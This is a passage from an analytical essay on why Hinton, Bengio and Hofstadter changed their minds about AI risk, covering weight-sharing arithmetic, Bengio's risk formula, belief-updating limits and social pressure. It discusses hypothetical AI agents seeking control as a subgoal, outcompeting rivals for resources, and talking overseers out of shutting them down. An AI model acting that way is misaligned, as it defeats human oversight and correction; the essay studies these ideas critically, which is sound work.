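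People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring. Hinton told *The New Yorker*'s Joshua Rothman that a list of one person's synapse strengths would be no use to anybody else (*Geoffrey Hinton*, WNYC Studios).

Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in Mitchell's interview series *Machine Learning*, that he expects pooling experience across copies to matter more once AI systems act in the real world. A computer can read a library thousands of times faster than a person, but it can't hurry a customer who takes a day to answer an email. A thousand copies that each spend a day dealing with customers, however, collect nearly three years of experience between them.

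### Trillions of bits against speech

Hinton also quantified the difference, telling Mitchell that copies of a network with a trillion weights share on the order of a trillion bits each time they pool their changes, whereas a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits and people who talk share perhaps ten bits a second. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* repeats the comparison, credits Hinton, and gives the human rate as "a few bits per second". In 2019, the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured a higher rate, about 39 bits a second, across 17 languages.

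Even at that rate, a speaker who tried to read out a trillion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number, would need a long time:

10¹² × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² ÷ 39 ≈ 2.05 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 6,500 years

A speaker who finished today would have had to start around 4500 BC, more than a thousand years before anyone invented writing.

The arithmetic is right, but the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much knowledge is shared. Most of what the copies send one another is redundant. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues showed that they could compress the gradients of several networks 270 to 600 times without losing accuracy. If the same held for a trillion-weight network, starting from the 32-bit numbers they used, reading one update aloud would take roughly 40 to 100 years instead of thousands. Speech conveys more than its bit count suggests, because it draws on what the listener already knows.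 "The bridge is down" takes about a second to say and can change a driver's whole route. The linguists' figure measures how hard the next syllable is to predict, so it would be about the same for a shopping list and a geometry proof.

Because of these discounts, Hinton's phrase to Mitchell, "billions of times better than us at sharing", is a poor measure of how much more the machines can learn. The gap is still large. A company can install everything a trained network has learned about programming on a new computer in minutes, while a student needs years to learn it from a teacher.

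### Whether backpropagation beats the brain

Pooling explains how digital models can read so much, and Hinton thinks they may also learn better from what they read. According to Fortune (2023), he estimated that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots about 1 trillion. At a conference covered by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said the models know roughly a thousand times as much as a person. By those estimates, a model stores 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection, and Hinton suspects that backpropagation is a better learning procedure than whatever the brain uses. He told the CBMM panel that such an intelligence needs too much energy to have evolved, so people had to build it.

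People, however, learn from far less data than language models do. Meta trained the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion word fragments, or about 11 trillion words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 80 years takes in fewer than 0.9 billion. If a model knows a thousand times as much as a person after training on about 13,000 times as much language, it has learned less from each word.

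The brain also has almost the opposite problem, with many connections and little experience. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion connections has about 40,000 connections per second of life. Llama had about 37 word fragments per weight. A method that is good at packing a lot of text into few connections may be poor at learning from little experience with many connections. Hinton's ratio therefore does not show that backpropagation would beat the brain at the brain's own task.

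Hinton replied to the objection about data on the CBMM panel. Researchers used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that started from nothing, he said, and that was unfair, because the undergraduate brings a lifetime of background knowledge to any new task. If the network is a large language model, which also has plenty of background knowledge, the difference in how many examples each needs is much smaller. LeCun has made human learning look less frugal still, by estimating that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. (He meant this as an argument that text is not enough.)

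In *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet argues that models mostly retrieve procedures they stored during training, rather than learning new skills from a few examples. He says they fail on anything unfamiliar, much as an image model will label a leopard-print sofa a leopard. Chollet also designed a test called ARC, in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on it, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not met before. That answers the claim that models only retrieve, although o3 needed a great deal of computation for each puzzle.

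Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the CBMM panel another explanation for why the models know so much. He compared the internet, a vast store of material that people had built up over decades, to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution, since both were already there when needed. If he is right, much of the models' knowledge comes from the people who wrote it down, and a learner that depends on human writing might stop improving near the level of its sources.

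### What the results of 2025 and 2026 add

In 2025 AI companies relied much more on training models on the models' own attempts at problems. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek published an example. It took a model already trained on a huge body of text, gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones, without showing it any human-written solutions. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. In this kind of training a model makes many attempts in parallel, and the lessons from all of them go into one set of weights, so it is Hinton's mechanism applied to experience instead of text. The result weakens the worry that models cannot get beyond what people have written, though DeepSeek's model still needed human text to start from.

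Models have improved greatly in mathematics and programming since then. This is good evidence that digital systems can acquire more skill than their critics expected, but only weak evidence about how much they learn from each example, because the companies also used far more computation and practice. The distinction may not matter much to someone worried about danger, since a system that learns a tenth as much from each page but reads ten thousand times as many pages still ends up knowing more.

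However, Hinton's image of 10,000 people with shared knowledge does not describe the chatbots people use. Developers normally freeze a model's weights once training ends, so a model that talks to a million people learns nothing lasting from them unless its developer trains it again. In a 2026 talk reported by the software company Workday, Hinton said current models lack "fast weights", temporary changes in connection strength that store recent events. He thinks these are how the brain competes with the networks behind today's chatbots. He made nearly the same complaint in April 2022, so he has never thought digital systems better in every respect. Specialists still argue over the comparison. A March 2026 Microsoft Research podcast contrasted language models with the brain's continuous learning and discussed whether today's AI is truly intelligent.

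Hinton repeated his argument on a podcast in June 2026, still describing copying and averaging as much better than what brains have. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* reproduced the passage.

### From better learning to danger

None of this implies that the machines are dangerous. The abstract for Hinton's public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, reproduced in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), ends by suggesting that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people. A later version, for his lecture on whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence, adds that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. This addition needs two more premises, that such a system might want control and that people would fail to stop it, and neither follows from facts about learning.

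Bengio's FAQ keeps these things apart by asking experts for the probabilities of four statements:

- A: within ten years, a midsize company will be able to afford to build superhuman AI.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: existing defences will protect people even if A happens and B or C follows.

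He then estimates the risk of catastrophe, assuming no new regulation, as:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

With invented values of 50%, 20%, 30% and 70% for P(A), P(B), P(C) and P(D), the risk is 6.6%. If Hinton's argument about learning raised P(A) to 90%, the risk would be 11.9%. The argument might also lower P(D), since a faster learner is harder to defend against. If P(D) fell to 50% as well, the risk would be 19.8%. But the argument gives no reason to change P(C), the chance that the system ends up with dangerous goals.

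Hinton has a separate argument for why AI systems might seek control. He told Rothman that an effective agent has to break its goal into subgoals, as someone who wants to fly back to the US must first get to an airport. Gaining more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, so an AI system would need only a goal and enough planning skill to seek it, without any lust for power. Hinton also discussed competition in a 2024 Oxford lecture, summarised by Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*. He argued that if superintelligent systems compete, the ones that grab the most resources will become the smartest, and the most aggressive will win out.

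The doubtful step is the inference that a system that is good at learning will have goals of its own. A system could know more than everyone alive and still do nothing until somebody asked it a question. Hinton concedes part of this when he writes that digital intelligences, which did not evolve, should be less susceptible to wars. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that the philosopher Jennifer Nagel asked him in Toronto in October 2023 whether the best AI systems might find people interesting enough to take their side. Bengio's work at LawZero is a bet that a system can be highly capable without having goals of its own.

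However, companies have good commercial reasons to build agents that pursue goals, and Hinton does not expect them to hold back. In March he warned that they were chasing profits with no meaningful plan for what comes after superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). These incentives are a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, but they do not show that such systems would try to control people. An agent with a small task and a deadline, such as booking a flight, would rarely gain enough from controlling people to justify the effort. The argument that agents would seek control is stronger for long, open-ended tasks, such as running a company profitably for ten years. These are also the tasks customers would pay most for.

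Hinton's remaining premise is that people could not stop such a system. He told Mitchell that technology executives imagine themselves as a chief executive with a much cleverer secretary, whom they can always fire. He thinks that plan will fail because the secretary could talk the boss out of it. But in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called it crazy to be sure either that everything will be fine or that the machines will take over.

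### What was new to Hinton in 2023

| Premise | Hinton before 2023 | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of a digital model can run on many machines | Said so in April 2022 | Unchanged |
| Copies pool what they learn much faster than people can | A familiar fact about training | Saw how much it mattered |
| Backpropagation may learn better than the brain | Thought more brain-like AI would work better | Reversed |
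| Superhuman AI is close | Thought it a long way off | Reversed |
| Capable agents will seek control | Had met Bostrom's warnings by 2015 | Began to stress it |
| Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones | Said so in 2015 | Unchanged |

The two reversed rows match what he said at the time. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would be more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

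The table also makes it unlikely that the argument was the whole cause. In April 2022 Hinton knew that digital models could be copied exactly and how the copies train together, and he was not alarmed. Over the following year he failed to find a brain-like method that could match backpropagation, and language models got much better. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of his Toronto lecture gives the rapid advance of those models, together with copying and sharing, as his reasons for sounding the alarm. He probably became convinced by the models' progress that something needed explaining, and then found in the argument a reason to expect that progress to continue.

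Hinton's reasons are public, so someone who can judge them learns little more from his opinion itself. How well an outsider can judge them depends on the premise. Copying models and pooling what they learn is ordinary engineering, anyone can check the arithmetic on how little information speech carries, and the airport argument about subgoals requires no technical knowledge. It is much harder to judge whether backpropagation beats the brain, because nobody knows what learning procedure the brain uses, and the best guide to how good a rival to backpropagation might be is the experience of trying to build one. Hinton tried for decades and badly wanted to succeed, so his giving up is some evidence that digital systems will go further than brains, even for someone who has followed every step of his argument.

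## First-hand experience of the models as a cause

Hinton's comparison of brains and computers explains only part of his alarm. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, Hinton tells the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that two things together made him realise how dangerous AI was, one of which was seeing chatbots explain why a joke was funny. Bengio also traces his change of mind to the weeks after he first tried a particular model. An outsider needs to know whether these researchers learned something from the models or only came to feel something they already believed.

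### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Hinton was talking about PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022. Google's paper on PaLM included some of the model's explanations of jokes. In one joke, Google had hired an eloquent whale for its TPU chip team, and the whale showed the team how to communicate between two different pods. PaLM explained that a pod can be a group of TPUs or a group of whales. In The Spectator's 2023 *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton said this ability "shocked" him and led him to think that digital systems might be a much better form of intelligence, which would then replace people. He told Kantrowitz that explaining a joke "had always been a criterion for me" of whether a system really understands.

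The dates complicate this account. Hinton was not yet alarmed in April 2022, when Google published PaLM's explanations, and he did not go public for about another year. By then he had other examples, so the joke was probably one surprise among several. Fortune reported that in May 2023 he told the BBC that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person and could already do simple reasoning, and that he gave the rate of progress as the reason to worry.

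Bengio gave a fuller account in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from their own. Bengio understood the argument but thought it would matter only in the distant future, and he carried on with his research.

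When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and those he found suggested that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. But within a month or two he was more and more impressed. The best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected at all. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little besides the amount of computation and data. This was awkward for him because he had written papers on the ingredients such models lacked. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply them. Both GPT-4's improvement and the possibility that his method would work gave him reason to think human-level AI was closer than he had supposed.

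Then he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. This conclusion bears directly on the danger, but he reached it by reading, and he could have done much of that reading in 2019.

In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published a list of silly questions that GPT-3 had answered badly, and concluded that it had no concepts behind its words. A year later he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in the interview *Doug Hofstadter*, that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once expected computers to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, but was now torn between five years, 20 years and having no idea.

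Hofstadter still noticed mistakes, such as ChatGPT's "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, though 4 is a counterexample. But he thinks that symbols have meaning when they track the world consistently over a long time, and he felt that the chatbots' words increasingly did. It also surprised him that a network whose signals travel in only one direction could think deeply.

His change was less sudden than it seems from the podcast. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk*, a forum post about the interview, notes that he had been saying such things privately since at least 2014. That year he told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified, according to a 2019 book by Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student. He mainly feared then that human creativity would turn out to be a bag of tricks. In 2023 he told Kim that AI might make people as insignificant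 as cockroaches, and that it was conceivable, but not clear, that AI would destroy them. He is therefore a strong example of a reversal about what machines can do, but a weaker one about loss of control.

### Surprise and vividness

A researcher who is surprised by what a new model does has learned something, mostly about how soon superhuman AI might arrive. A new model can also make an old argument feel real. Bengio wrote that in 2019 he "had not fully digested" what Russell's argument meant for him emotionally. To the extent that ChatGPT only made him take the argument more seriously, his change of mind gives an outsider no extra reason to believe it.

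How much a researcher should learn from an ability depends on how much they expected it. For any claim H and observation E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

The inequality holds because H and E together cannot be more probable than H alone. If someone gave language models an 80% chance of explaining jokes by 2022, seeing it happen should multiply their credence in any claim by at most 1.25. If they had given it a 5% chance, the limit would be 20.

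However, a surprising ability may also mean that people had chosen a poor sign of intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion, and he concluded that chess was more mechanical than he had realised. Hinton could have drawn the same conclusion about explaining jokes. His own reading seems better to me only in that PaLM could also translate, write code and answer questions, so it had not passed his test with a method that worked only on jokes.

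The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described how a vivid example affected his own beliefs in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. That April, researchers had put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the paper, his gut feeling that he lived in a simulation grew stronger. But a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that someone would run such an experiment, so he had learned almost nothing from it.

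Carlsmith doesn't think people should always ignore such feelings. A young man on his way to war may say that the trenches will be unpleasant and still have little idea of what he is agreeing to. On AI, Carlsmith mostly trusts his later, closer reaction over his earlier, distant one. He makes an exception for people who know they overreact up close. Someone with a flying phobia, for example, should not raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today because they will panic on the plane tomorrow.

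Vividness can therefore correct a credence that was too low without adding any evidence about AI. An outsider should then give less weight to the researcher's earlier calm. In the earlier example, an expert's calm lowered a listener's estimate of the risk from 5% to 3.9%. If the listener later learns that the expert was calm only because the danger had never felt real, the estimate should go back to 5%, but no higher unless the expert has also found some evidence.

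### How far a rational credence can be expected to rise

Carlsmith asked whether people can reasonably say that the risk is tiny and also expect better models to frighten them. They can, but only within limits, because a rational person's credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by the probability of each. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise their credence.

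Suppose someone has a credence p, and q is the probability that it will ever reach x times p. Imagine that they stop updating the first time it does. Their final credence is then at least xp with probability q, and at least zero otherwise, so:

p ≥ q × xp, which means q ≤ 1/x

The chance that a credence will ever double is therefore at most 50%, and the chance that it will ever grow tenfold is at most 10%. Someone with a credence of 1% has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%, because that is a fiftyfold rise.

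The limit matters most for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, and later thought that was too high. If a new model raised someone's estimate from one in five million to 1% just by being impressive, they should have thought beforehand that the chance of so impressive a model was at most one in 50,000. Few people who had followed AI would have said that. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

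It is much less demanding for moderate credences. On the assumptions used earlier, Bengio's credence in superhuman AI by 2043 roughly quadrupled, and a rational person could have given a rise that large about a one in four chance in advance.

Carlsmith used GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023, to show how the mistake arises. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model is far away and does not feel frightening, so they guess that they would put the risk at only 20% if it were scary smart, and arrive at 18% overall. If GPT-6 then turns out to be scary smart and they jump to 50%, they will think they have learned a lot from it, but most of the jump comes from mispredicting their own reaction.

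He had done something similar. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Those figures imply that if he saw such AI, he would put the risk at only about 8%. He soon realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his estimate. He allows that he may have seen some new evidence in between, but he suspects the 5% was simply wrong.

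The limit applies to the average of the possible changes, so the most likely direction of change can still be quite predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election will probably be more sure after reading the newspaper, and the small chance of a large drop in confidence balances the large chance of a tiny rise. Carlsmith borrows another example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger's risk of death is now 8%, and there is an 80% chance that no sign will appear and the risk will rise to 10%.

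AI risk may work the same way for someone who thinks superhuman AI is likely but not certain to arrive by some date. Their worry should grow as the date approaches and nothing stops progress, but only up to the probability they give to things going wrong once such AI exists. If the passenger reaches the place where the sign should be and suddenly puts the risk of death at 50%, the missing sign cannot explain it. Similarly, shorter timelines cannot take a researcher from 8% to 50% if they had put the danger from superhuman AI at 10%.

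Carlsmith argues that a person who started with an absurdly low estimate should still move to the right number as fast as they can and just say "oops". But the change gives a listener new evidence about AI only if it comes from a discovery rather than the correction of an earlier mistake.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) built a test from the same principle in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure the *movement* of a credence p as the sum of its squared changes, and its *uncertainty* as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when a person is certain. For a rational person, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind by large amounts without becoming surer is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes very sure with hardly any movement is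 probably underreacting.

Two coin tosses illustrate this. Before the tosses, the credence that both coins will land heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

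But the equality between movement and reduction in uncertainty holds only on average. A researcher who goes from 1% to 50% has a movement of 0.24, while their uncertainty has risen by 0.24, so they have moved 0.48 too much. A researcher who goes from 1% to zero has moved 0.0098 too little. Forty-nine such researchers exactly balance the one who went to 50%. So an outsider who sees only the one who went to 50% can't tell whether that person overreacted or was the one in fifty who should have moved.

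Longer records are of limited help. For someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, the simplest limit Augenblick and Rabin derive rules out rational updating, at the usual 95% level, only when total movement passes 5. That would take more than 20 swings between 25% and 75%. They believe the true threshold is closer to 1.31, or about five or six such swings. But Hinton and Bengio have each made one large public change, and nobody has yet learned the truth about AI catastrophe. A single record with very little movement can never fail the test, because a rational person watching for a rare event that never happens also moves very little.

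The test works better on large groups. In their 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Those whose beliefs moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so overreacting seems to be a fairly stable trait. Testing whether Hinton has it would require dated, numerical forecasts from him on many other questions.

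### What they would have said in advance

A practical test is to ask whether the researcher would have been as worried if someone had told them in advance exactly what the model would do. If so, the information changed their mind, and how much it should count depends on how unlikely they had thought that behavior was. If the description alone would not have worried them, their concern came mostly from the vividness of seeing the model.

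Hinton and Bengio would probably have changed their minds about timing if someone had reliably told them in advance what the models would be able to do. Hinton had long treated explaining a joke as a sign of real understanding, so a reliable description in 2015 of PaLM explaining jokes would probably have shaken him. Bengio had argued in print that language models lacked important ingredients for reasoning. If someone had convinced him in 2019 that a model without those ingredients would master language within four years, he would have had to shorten his timeline at once.

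Neither man clearly passes the test on the question of danger. In his December 2024 interview with the Nobel Prize organisation, Hinton said he had always thought superintelligence was far off and that people could worry about it later. He wished he had thought about it sooner, and remarked that most people don't think about the problem until it gets close. He seems to have already known the argument and begun to attend to it when he came to expect superintelligence earlier. If so, only his new estimate of the date counts as evidence, not his new attention to the argument.

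People's memories of what they expected are unreliable, so written predictions are better evidence of surprise than later interviews. For example, Hofstadter's list of GPT-3's mistakes, written a year before he changed his mind, shows what he thought the models could not do. However, his private fears since 2014 suggest that he was less sure than he sounded.

The same Nobel interview also contains a sign that newer models were no longer surprising Hinton. He had guessed a year earlier that AI smarter than people had a 50% chance of arriving in 5 to 20 years, and he now made it 4 to 19. He had subtracted the year that had passed and changed nothing else. (His views on control have since shifted slightly towards hope. He is more optimistic than a year or two earlier that people could design AI that will "care about us", according to a profile on CEOInterviews.)

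### Measuring what changes people's minds

Researchers have more data on how arguments change people's views of AI risk than on how using AI changes them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone, as he argues in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

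About 180 people came, and 89 answered anonymous surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change |
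|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern fits the idea that an argument changes the estimates of people who have not heard it and has little effect on those who have. The groups began with similar estimates, so greater initial worry does not explain why the experts stayed put. But the experts were self-described, and the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people, too few to show a trend.

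The newcomers' rise also looks like a case of Carlsmith's problem. People who go to a talk with that title know they will hear a case for danger, so a rational audience should not expect to leave 12 points more worried. The rise could still be rational if Soares was more convincing than attendees expected. They all heard the same talk, so they would then all move together. Kestin and Soares point out that some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to come, and its starting median was about 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

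*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that professionals who knew less about AI safety worried less. Field surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training or experience, about a tenth of those he had emailed. About 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the argument about subgoals that Hinton makes with his airport example. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

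Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to, made up about 9% of the sample and were far more worried than everyone else, so they may account for much of the link between knowing the research and worrying about risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, so one explains about 5% of the variation in the other.

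Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, which ranged from Russell's case for concern to a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, and their opinions barely changed after any of the readings. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, Russell's text should have changed opinions more, though a reading of less than five minutes is a weak substitute for years of familiarity.

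The survey also offers weak evidence that using and building the models is not enough to cause alarm. Industry engineers and researchers agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 to the academics' 3.27 on a five-point scale. But the industry group had fewer than 20 people, and people who find AI alarming may avoid industry jobs.

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 members of the adult public in December 2025 about their use of chatbots and their worries. Nearly 93% had used a chatbot, 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% were worried about the risks. The paper's statistical models relate these attitudes to characteristics such as age and gender, not to how much people use chatbots. A simple comparison of users with non-users would also be unreliable because there were so few non-users. The sample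 may be unusually keen on technology, since the polling company Ipsos found in 2026 that 58% of people in the UK had used a chatbot.

Even a clear link between use and worry would not establish the cause, because worried people may avoid chatbots and enthusiasts may use them heavily. An experiment could provide better evidence by asking people to predict what a new model can do and how worried they would be if they were right, then giving a random half of them access to it for a month. If the model did only what they had predicted but they became more worried than they had expected, the cause would be the vividness of the experience.

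## Social pressure and freedom to speak as causes

Outsiders know Hinton's and Bengio's beliefs only through what the two men say, and people can change what they say without changing what they believe. Bengio's 2023 essay on his change of mind includes an example from physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and, according to his colleague Leo Szilard, thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Two people who thought a chain reaction equally likely could therefore have told reporters opposite things.

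Fermi was following a scientific habit of caution, but researchers may also hold back because they fear how others will react. The economist Timur Kuran studied this in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). *Preference falsification* is publicly saying something other than what one believes because of social pressure. Kuran had a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misreporting beliefs about facts, but many writers use the first term for both. In his account, people weigh the punishment they expect for speaking against the discomfort of hiding what they think. The punishment shrinks as more people speak, so many will speak once enough others have. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who had privately detested their governments for years.

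### Ten researchers with different thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of process in 1978. He defined a person's *threshold* as the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten researchers all privately think that people might lose control of AI. The boldest will say so whatever anyone else does. The next will speak once one other person has, the next once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. Once the boldest speaks, the second does too, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

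If the researcher who was waiting for three others drops out, perhaps because they have taken a job with a strict press office, the first three still speak. The next in line needs four, so they stay quiet, and so does everyone more cautious. Nine worried researchers remain, but six of them say nothing. If the researcher who needed one other had dropped out instead, only the boldest would have spoken, and without the boldest nobody would have. If each of the ten is equally likely to drop out, only 4.5 of the other nine will speak on average.

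Granovetter's own example was a crowd of a hundred people, each with a threshold for how many others must be rioting before they join, running from 0 to 99. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the riot shrinks from a hundred people to one. He pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, though the crowds are almost identical.

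If the count is stuck at three, an outsider with nothing to lose can restart the chain by speaking. The researcher who needed four then joins in, and the rest follow. Nobody in the model has learned anything about AI or changed their private beliefs, unlike in an information cascade, where people adopt the opinions of those who spoke before them. But a reporter who saw seven new warnings in a week might conclude that something alarming had happened in a laboratory.

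Thresholds also make silence hard to interpret. If 30% of a company's researchers are worried and only one in ten of those says so, a particular researcher's silence should lower the estimated chance that they are worried from 30% to about 28%. Ignoring the silence would be a much smaller mistake than taking it to mean the researcher isn't worried.

### Hinton's loyalty and Bengio's self-image

Hinton gives a more complicated account of leaving Google than the usual one, repeated by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, that he left specifically to speak freely about risk. When *The New York Times* reported his departure, he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how that would affect Google, and that he had not left to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. In 2025 he told the podcast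 host Steven Bartlett that he had retired because he was 75 and found programming harder, and had only timed it so that he could speak freely at a conference at MIT. He said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but that people at a big company censor themselves even if they could get away with saying more.

Loyalty of this kind discourages statements that might hurt the employer. Hinton's remarks before May 2023 may therefore understate his worry, and outsiders can take his later ones closer to face value. But the constraint can't have been very strong, since he already worked at Google when he gave his grim 2015 interview to *The New Yorker*.

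Hinton's own reasoning leads him to a figure of more than 50% (his *independent impression*), which he lowers to 10 to 20% after allowing for what others think (his *all-things-considered belief*). Since he has disclosed both figures, giving the lower one in interviews is not preference falsification.

Social pressure seems to have influenced what Bengio believed. He had built his career and identity around the idea that his research was good for humanity. After reading Russell's book, he still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. He could easily reassure himself that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, that society would benefit long before any danger arose, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. Bengio thinks most people want to see themselves as fundamentally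 good, so they brush aside the idea that their work might be destructive.

An anonymous questionnaire in 2021 might have revealed fears that a researcher was hiding from colleagues, but Bengio had none to hide and would probably have given the same answer in private as in public. His account is a reason to give less weight to his earlier lack of concern, and perhaps to that of others whose life's work is AI, but it adds no evidence of danger beyond the arguments he now accepts. Attributing a view to the need to protect one's self-image is also too easy to do to opponents, since nearly everyone in the debate has a self-image to protect. Bengio says that biases probably still affect his own thinking, and he asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

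### Pressure towards worry

Bengio's essay also describes an emotional pull in the other direction. He writes that he cannot ignore his feelings for his grandson, who was then 20 months old. Those feelings are a good reason to care about a 10% risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 1%.

Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have also been publicly known for warning about AI risk. Journalists call them for warnings, and they sign letters with people who share their concern. Funding for Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, depends on others thinking the problem is real, though financial interests are a reason to discount opinions somewhat on every side of the debate. Returning to their old view would disappoint many of their new allies.

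Hinton and Bengio have both kept some independence so far. Hinton's 2025 idea about maternal instincts made his message more hopeful and brought him no obvious advantage. Bengio's optimism in January 2026 is weaker evidence of independence because it was about his own institute's research.

Worried colleagues can also punish people for compromise. When Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, two people who shared most of his fears criticized him in the comments on his announcement. One, who had once been affiliated with OpenAI, thought Christiano had in effect committed himself not to discuss AI companies honestly, and resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. The other mocked him for softening his language.

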